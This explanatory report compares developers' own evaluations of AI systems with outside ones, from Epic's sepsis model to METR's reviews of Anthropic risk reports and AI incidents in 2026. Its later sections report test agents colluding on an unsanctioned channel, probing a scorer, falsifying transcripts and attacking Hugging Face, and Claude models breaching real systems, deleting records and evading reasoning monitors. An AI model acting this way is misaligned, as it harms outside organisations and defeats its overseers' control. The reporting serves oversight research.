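Researchers have compared a vendor's figures for a sepsis model with patients' outcomes. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Some of these hospitals later checked its risk scores against their own patients' outcomes.

The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic's documentation reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, from tests at three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan. At the alarm threshold they examined, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases,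 and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

### Epic's models in other hospitals

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared Epic's own figures with outside ones for a range of its predictive models. It found 22 outside studies covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Outside AUC | Outside studies |
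|---|---|---|---|
| Death or unplanned transfer to intensive care | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |

Every outside figure is below Epic's figure or range, but the first two are only 0.01 lower. Epic had the same commercial interest in all six models, so a wish to impress customers cannot by itself explain why outside results were close to Epic's for some models but not others.

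Differences between the patients studied explain part of the gap between Epic's result and the outside results. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only people with cancer, and the model's AUCs in those studies were 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered people aged 65 or over in general, and the AUC was 0.82, which is closer to Epic's 0.89 but still well below it.

The best evidence on how patients affect results comes from Patrick Lyons and colleagues, who tested the sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the hospitals. The same team did all the testing, yet this spread of 0.18 is larger than the gap between the midpoint of Epic's range and the outside average. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside reports with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than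 chance, to 0.83.

Patel and colleagues suggest several causes for the gap. Epic trained its models on data from a few hospitals, so a model may have learned patterns that do not hold elsewhere. Patients and medical practice also change over time. Another suggested cause, different alarm thresholds across hospitals, is less convincing because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. The true gap may be larger than the table shows, since researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results.

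Epic's first sepsis model also used antibiotics as a predictor, a fault much like the one in the invented hospital's model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons Epic's results differed from everyone else's. Epic released a second version in 2022 to deal with such problems.

Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, while Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so outside results are not always worse than the developer's. All four health systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, which removed much of the difference between the training and test data. But the model had also changed, so the study cannot show how much the tuning contributed.

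On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that time. This removed between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model as Epic means hospitals to use it, but a hospital would have to include those cases to learn what share of all its sepsis patients the model could help.

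The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and its AUC also depended on how the researchers counted those scores. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when they judged the model once per hospital visit, but 0.72 when they judged every score separately over the whole stay. A vendor and a hospital using different methods could therefore both report honest results that appear to conflict.

Even with the better AUC, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to test the model locally and plan how staff will handle false alarms.

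### New patients or new testers

In medical research, "external validation" means testing a model on patients whose data wasn't used to develop it. The model's developers may do this themselves, so a low score in an external validation doesn't necessarily come from outside assessors.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms that diagnose disease from medical images. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on data from other institutions, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* If the differences were due only to chance, about half the algorithms would have done worse. The review shows that performance usually falls on new data, but it does not compare one group of testers with another.

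*External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, from 2015, covers 127 newly published models for predicting medical risk. It distinguishes external validations by a model's own authors from those by different people, and treats the second kind as more stringent. Only 32 of the models had gone through either kind, so for most of them doctors had only the original authors' figures. The models that were externally validated were worse at separating higher-risk from lower-risk patients in those tests than in the original ones.

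*Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* offers a more direct comparison. It pools 14 studies of software that looks for age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina, and groups them by whether the software's vendor took part.

| | Vendor took part (6 studies) | Vendor did not (8 studies) | Chance of so large a gap if vendors made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
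| Diseased patients correctly flagged | 93% | 89% | 21% |
| Healthy patients correctly cleared | 96% | 88% | 7% |

The second gap would matter a great deal in a clinic. Among 1,000 healthy patients, the software would wrongly flag 40 according to the vendors' studies and 120 according to the others. But there were only 14 studies, and they tested different software on different patients, so either gap could be due to chance. The same analysis found almost no difference between studies with and without external validation, which suggests that testing on new data does not always lower a score.

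### Who sets the conditions: ARC-AGI-3

With general-purpose models, test settings can matter more than the data. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and goal by trial and error. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, verified both results, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

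ARC Prize had published a fuller breakdown for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, setup adapted for OpenAI | Rounded cost, standard setup | Rounded cost, adapted setup |
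|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

The setups differ in what the model retains between the many separate requests that make up a game. Under the standard setup, it retains only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. This made the amount of reasoning almost irrelevant. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to none.

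The ARC Prize Foundation ran both tests, so the 37-point gap between the best scores is not due to a difference between testers. No one reported a false number, and the foundation published both scores on the day the model launched.

The standard setup is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same simple interface. A customer who will run the model with OpenAI's software learns more from the adapted setup's score.

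An assessor who wants to know the worst a model could do also needs the adapted setup, because a criminal would use whatever worked best. An independent assessor who tests for dangerous abilities with a plain setup could report that a model is much less capable than it is. The developer might be happy to agree, because although it gains from high scores in advertisements, it gains from low scores when the test is whether its model can help an attacker.

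Quoting a score without its test conditions can mislead readers. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives the 99.9% score without mentioning the setup. Many readers then saw that figure beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but the 7.8% came from the standard setup. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points instead of 92. Constantin acknowledges that her own publication printed the mismatched comparison. She also reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch, so the date of any company score is worth noting.

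Outside figures can also be close to a company's own. OpenAI reported 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), QbitAI put the score at 97.6% and reported that Epoch had declared the tier saturated, meaning it was now too easy to show differences between the best models.

A developer's test result is harder to judge when the developer also wrote the test. OpenAI wrote one to measure whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. To check these results, an outsider would need the tasks, the scoring rules and the settings, including whether Astra also ran without those safeguards.

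In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft guidance on running and reporting benchmark tests of language models. The notice asking for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Until companies and outsiders routinely publish their test settings, readers will often be unable to tell why one model has two different scores.

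### What developers leave out

Developers also decide which results to publish. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They searched these for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

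A report scored 0 on each subject it didn't mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. The developers' release reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Google had the highest average in a sample of 16 developers, at 1.30.

Part of this gap probably arises because Reuel and colleagues compared specialist studies with general reports. They searched for outside work by subject, using phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a topic, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. A peer-reviewed paper about bias will explain how it measured bias, whereas a developer's release report covers a model as a whole and scored 0 for each of the seven subjects it left out. They also scored only the amount of detail, not the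 quality of the evaluations.

Changes in companies' own reporting are more revealing because they don't depend on that comparison. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had provided this information before, so difficulty alone is a poor explanation for the decline.

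Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said of bias that "it's something we downplay", given the political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. A third cited the lack of meaningful evaluations for most kinds of social impact. Ten interviews can't show how common each reason is, but the first two interviewees described decisions about what to disclose.

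The reports alone don't show whether a developer never tested for bias or tested and kept the result private. In DeAngelo's terms, a missing result could be a failure of detection or of reporting. A rule requiring developers to list the evaluations they ran, including unpublished ones, would help outsiders tell which it was.

Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps in developers' reporting. They can test a public model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't work out what the developer paid its content moderators or how much electricity it used in training. Only 8% of the developers' reports covered working conditions, and there were few outside studies of the subject. Even developers may lack some facts about energy use, because companies that rent out computing power sometimes refuse to say where their data centres are.

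Outside researchers also choose what to study, and they concentrated on popular models, mostly from the United States and China. The developer of a less popular model may therefore be the only source of information about it, even if that developer publishes little.

### Counting faults found by internal and outside teams

Two teams can get different results from the same material because they differ in skill and effort, as the recheck of New York City's bias audits suggested. In red-teaming, each team also invents its own attacks, so the number of faults each reports is a poor measure of what the second team added.

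The invented program with 200 faults shows why. The internal and outside teams each find 120, and their lists share about 90 faults if the teams have the same strengths, but only about 54 if they have opposite strengths.

The overlap can also give a rough estimate of the total number of faults. Outsiders with the same strengths as the internal team found 90 of the 120 faults on its list, or 75%. If they also found 75% of all the faults, the total would be 120 ÷ 0.75, or 160. This is below the real total of 200 because both teams tend to find the same easy faults, so 75% overstates the share of all faults that the outsiders found. Outsiders with opposite strengths would find only 45% of the internal team's faults, and the estimate would be too high, at about 267.

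A developer that wants to show what outside red-teaming contributed should publish the overlap between its own team's findings and the outside team's, and describe both teams' methods. It should also give both teams the same version of the model and a comparable amount of time, or say how these differed. Otherwise, a raw count can make the team with the longer contract or the looser definition of a fault look more effective.

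### A trial of an outside assurance method

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University try to give outside assessors a common method. Assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its AI system affects, and collect data, code and documents. They then use a grid to rate each stage of the work, from deciding whether AI is needed to monitoring the finished system. Each stage gets one rating for how the team went about it and another for the result.

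Assessors finish by giving the whole system one of four grades. They give the lowest when the organisation did not provide enough access to judge the system. This is a sensible way to report a lack of access, because readers can't mistake it for a pass.

The researchers tried the process on two systems. One labelled documents for a large private company, which had already stopped using it, and the researchers interviewed four people there. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing, and they interviewed seven people about it. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the process and asked for their opinions.

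Kim and colleagues report early signs that the process can identify problems specific to each system. But the trial had no comparison group, so it does not show whether the assessors found problems that the organisations' own staff had missed, or whether an ordinary review by those staff would have found the same ones. The researchers accept that a one-off audit might find similar problems.

The trial was also a limited test of the method because members of the team that designed the process applied it themselves. They used the first system to develop the rating grid and then changed their interview questions, so only the second system offered a reasonably fresh test. The team also defines a third party broadly, as anyone outside the group that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a separate department of the same company.

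The researchers call their evidence exploratory. They say a true test of effectiveness would randomly assign some organisations to use the process, follow all of them over time, and compare whether their systems improved. That study would still test only this method. To learn whether outsiders do better than insiders, researchers would have to give both the same process.

### How much independence explains

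To measure how a tester's independence affects a score, a developer and an outsider would have to test the same version of a system on the same data with the same settings. None of the comparisons above does this. The Epic studies differed in their patients as well as their testers, and the ARC-AGI-3 comparison involved one tester using different settings.

An independent tester who repeated Epic's analysis at its three original sites would probably have got much the same AUC. The outside researchers learned more because they studied different patients. Epic could have learned the same thing by testing at more hospitals before release, although it would then have had to decide whether to publish the result.

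Independence still matters, because a developer's interests can influence which hospitals it picks and which setup it advertises. Part of a gap that appears to come from data or settings may therefore come from a self-serving choice, and readers can't tell from the scores alone whether a choice was self-serving or honest. The eye-disease studies come closest to a direct estimate. Vendors' results there were four to eight percentage points better, though even that difference could be due to chance.

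Independence has a clearer effect on what the public gets to see. Some developers admit that they leave out subjects that might embarrass them, and outsiders have published detailed work on several of those subjects. This evidence supports asking someone other than the developer to choose which results must be reported, though it doesn't show that independence explains the whole difference between 0.77 and 2.64.

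NIST's evaluation programme, which uses hidden data, could make it easier to separate these causes. NIST (2026) plans to score every model on a task in the same way and publish the scores with margins of uncertainty. If developers published their own scores for the same tasks, using the same settings, a large remaining gap would suggest that the developers' test data had been too easy or had leaked into training. The programme launched in July 2026 with only three tests and results from one model.

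## Reviews and investigations at AI companies, 2025 to 2026

The simplest way to learn what an outside assessor adds is to give insiders and outsiders the same material and compare their findings. Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when it published a report on the dangers of one of its models along with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

### Two reviews of one report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they began writing, was very low but not negligible. Anthropic defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might secretly spoil AI safety research.

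Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for a separate Anthropic team called Alignment Stress-Testing. Both that team and METR could read the passages that Anthropic cut from the public version of the report. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, written by one of the report's authors, explains that the internal team had access to all the same information, checked the facts and reanalysed many of the results. METR could ask many parts of the company for information.

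Both reviews accepted the report's estimate of the risk but questioned some of its arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues agreed with most of the criticisms and published without waiting to settle the rest.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists nine minor issues and three significant ones, none serious enough to change the risk report's conclusion. METR thought the model might hide bad intentions without writing about them, and might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. It also wanted Anthropic to explain how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

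One of the minor issues METR raised was about the exercise in which teams of auditors looked for a planted objective in a model. METR was not surprised that the auditors caught behaviour so broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought Anthropic could learn little from the result about whether its methods would catch something rarer or more subtle.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. Anthropic addressed many of them by revising its report, so the published list understates what METR contributed.

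METR's most useful contribution was to ask whether training had discouraged Opus 4 from writing down harmful thoughts. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions, one of which was that training had put no such pressure on the model. This matters because Anthropic looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. If training penalises a model for writing down harmful thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out, and its written reasoning becomes a worse guide to its behaviour.

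Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that its answer might be wrong. It revised parts of the report, which acknowledges internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic has since moved away from this kind of training and credits METR with speeding up some of the changes.

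By asking a question, METR, an outside assessor, brought to light a problem that the authors and the internal reviewers had not raised. People with access to Anthropic's records found the training pressure when they looked for the answer. An internal reviewer with the same checklist could have prompted the same search.

METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting work in August, so its review was not independent of the internal one. If both reviews make the same criticism, METR may have found it independently or read it in the draft. Readers therefore cannot use the overlap between the reviews to estimate how many faults both missed.

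METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into each new model, so it took them on trust. It also wanted to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed to interview only one, whose answers were not substantially different. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement but changed nothing.

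### METR's reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports

METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. The terms varied, as the table shows for the 2025 review and three of the later ones.

| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over METR's text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The uncut report, other internal material and one employee | Review before publication | Nothing |
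| May 2026 | An internal review, the questions from a staff survey, and written answers | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, with a longer assessment | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redaction of non-public information | From the assessment, most of the evidence METR found most informative |

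In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. One covers the report METR received in February, and the other covers a version Anthropic had revised by 3 March. METR recommends the review of the February version. Publishing both improves on 2025, because readers can see which faults the report had before METR commented on it.

The May review was much more critical. It covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that a model could automate scientific research, including AI research. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to doing this. Its models had become too good for most of its tests of this ability, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

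The crucial question in the survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* therefore objects that the answers were compatible with any risk between 0% and 50%.

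Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but only after contacting five who had at first given some other answer. Following up only on the worrying answers could reduce their number but not increase it. METR, which had only summaries of the conversations, saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees eventually chose "unlikely" and one gave no direct answer. In its original review, METR treated the miscounted answer as a significant fault. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

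METR also criticised how Anthropic presented the survey to its staff. The title and opening line made clear that Anthropic would use the answers to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level. A heading above the main question referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this wording might lead employees to understate what the model could do. It had also found in its own experiments that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work.

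METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. A reviewer assessing the model before its release would not have had the evidence from public use.

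Anthropic supplied the facts behind some of these criticisms. It had disclosed the five original answers in the document it published with the model, and it told METR about the missing one. It also gave METR an internal review of the report, but METR lists that review as non-public, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's own reviewers had already objected to the survey.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on those weapons,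 so any favourable review it gave other sections is no evidence about these.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

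In November METR had much better access when it examined the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters despite the low risk, because an early warning is of little use if the company recognises it late.

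On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a longer study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information it removed was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

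Anthropic may have had good reasons for every cut, but readers have to take METR's reasoning largely on trust. METR reports that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic cut nothing from the October review, whose reviewers had seen far less. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been with its reviewer.

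### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the attack while its own investigation was still running. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, describes the outsiders' findings and the terms on which they worked.

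Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two originally planned. OpenAI invited them back after they asked how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete.

The extra visits improved the report by correcting a mistake that the investigators might have published if they had stopped after two days. They had thought that a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that played a large part in organising the others.

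OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded OpenAI's handling of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, so METR could explain what the agents did but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access. OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the general scope and terms, and kept the right to remove any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

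About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test.

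These figures come from about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. To read them all in the six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 70 a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as "often-unreliable". The data was missing a small part of the agents' communication, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked.

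OpenAI supplied the free access and unusually high usage limits, so its models probably did much of this analysis. If so, the investigators relied partly on models from the company that developed the agents they were investigating. Models tend to give higher grades to their own output and that of related models. Nobody has shown that this bias affected the Hugging Face findings, but people or other companies' models could check a sample.

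METR's discoveries are hard to separate from OpenAI's. OpenAI collected the data, answered the investigators' questions and was itself still learning about the attack. Its report drew partly on METR's work, and METR did not see that report before publication or try to confirm its claims. The count of 1,200 agents comes from an outside analysis of OpenAI's records, so it does not measure how much OpenAI had overlooked.

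### Critics of METR's independence

METR acknowledged that its relationship with companies affected the Hugging Face report, as it had for its Frontier Risk Report in May. It worried that developers might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this influenced its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. It also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR had reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone after Anthropic reviewed its 2025 text.

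METR stands by its claims and argues that the investigation set a strong precedent. OpenAI gave outsiders early access, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and more data when they asked. A harsher investigator might not have received any of this.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was not independent enough and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had.

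Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if the rules for accountants applied to it.

The point about authority is the hardest to answer, and it also applies to the OpenAI investigation, because OpenAI chose the dates and the investigators could return only if OpenAI invited them. The concern about staff also has some merit, since three people could not get through the evidence without using unreliable software to read much of it.

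Social ties are a reason for caution, but they do not show that METR's conclusions were wrong. METR has published findings that embarrassed both companies, including the miscounted survey answer and the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Still, only an investigator who had the same evidence and no such ties could show whether METR left out or softened anything important.

### Anthropic's four incidents

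On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later explained that the search had missed some relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in them.

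METR's upcoming investigation gave Anthropic a reason to go through its records again, although METR did not discover this incident itself. Air Force officials had noticed the same effect in developers who expected an outside check. Anthropic might eventually have found the missing transcripts without METR, but they had not turned up in an earlier search designed to find them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

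The search's success in finding all four known incidents is reassuring but weak evidence that it would find others. A search that missed three in every ten incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24), if its chances of finding each one were independent. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, which made them easier to find than incidents it did not know about.

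All four incidents happened in test environments built by the same outside evaluation partner. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In the most serious case, 15 outside systems installed a malicious software package from Claude Mythos 5.

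Outside evaluators can also introduce faults. Anthropic shares the responsibility because it regularly ran these tests before releasing models and did not notice the open connection either. The partner did not need a licence or have to pass an exam to show that it could build a secure test. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

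Insiders also corrected Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents. In July, the company described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs.

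To check the July explanation, researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An outside reader of the original transcript could have questioned the explanation but would have needed access to the model to test it this way.

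Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It also tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that the monitor would have missed the most serious incident because it too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. An outside assessor using a similar monitor could have made the same mistake, whatever its contract with Anthropic.

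METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR transcripts from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November.

METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, contains no report on the incidents. METR may still have published one, since the list also omits its Hugging Face report. The agreement shows that Anthropic was willing to grant wide access, but not yet what METR can find with it.

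### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had a similar problem in its own tests and reported it publicly on 4 August 2026. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

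Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had deliberately left the internet connection open. This was its standard practice for cybersecurity tests at the time, but it has since ended the practice. The model also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. AISI's choices made the harm possible, but they also exposed behaviour that a test without internet access might not have revealed.

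AISI published the first account of this incident, even though the account reflected badly on its own methods. Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour followed on 23 October, alongside a further report by AISI. Readers can check each organisation's account against the other's. Both had an interest in the findings, since Anthropic had built the model and AISI had designed the test.

### Outside tests of companies' monitoring

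METR has also looked for weaknesses in the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026 it reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported similar results from three weeks of testing at OpenAI by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research.

These exercises are better evidence of what outsiders can add than a review of a written report, because the testers tried to defeat the systems. They also had access that most outside assessors lack. But readers cannot tell from the summaries how many weaknesses the companies' own teams had already found, or whether those teams would have found the new ones given three weeks on the same task.

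### Why the published cases cannot settle the question

Companies decide which problems to publish and which outsiders to invite, so the published cases are not a fair sample. Suppose a company's staff find 100 faults in a year and it publishes 3 of them, while outside reviewers find 8 and publish 6. Someone who counted only the published faults would conclude that the outside reviewers found twice as many as the staff, when the staff found more than twelve times as many.

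The bias can also work in the opposite direction, because a company might fix a fault that an outsider reported privately and later describe the repair as its own improvement. METR's 2025 review shows how easily outsiders can lose credit, since most readers would not know about the faults Anthropic corrected between drafts if METR had not mentioned its earlier count.

Incidents that harm other organisations are also more likely to become public than faults that do no visible harm. Hugging Face could notice an attack on its systems, but a model that quietly did poor safety research would leave no outside victim to complain. Public incidents will therefore underrepresent these less visible faults, which insiders are better placed to notice because they work with the model every day.

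Nobody knows how many faults both the company and the outside reviewers missed. Outside reviewers usually work from records that the company has chosen or collected, so they can miss whatever the company left out by mistake. If Anthropic had given METR only the transcripts from its first search, the January incident would not have been among them.

The next paired review would be more informative if the internal team and the outside reviewer each submitted a dated list of faults before seeing the other's. The overlap between the lists would give a rough idea of how many faults both had missed.
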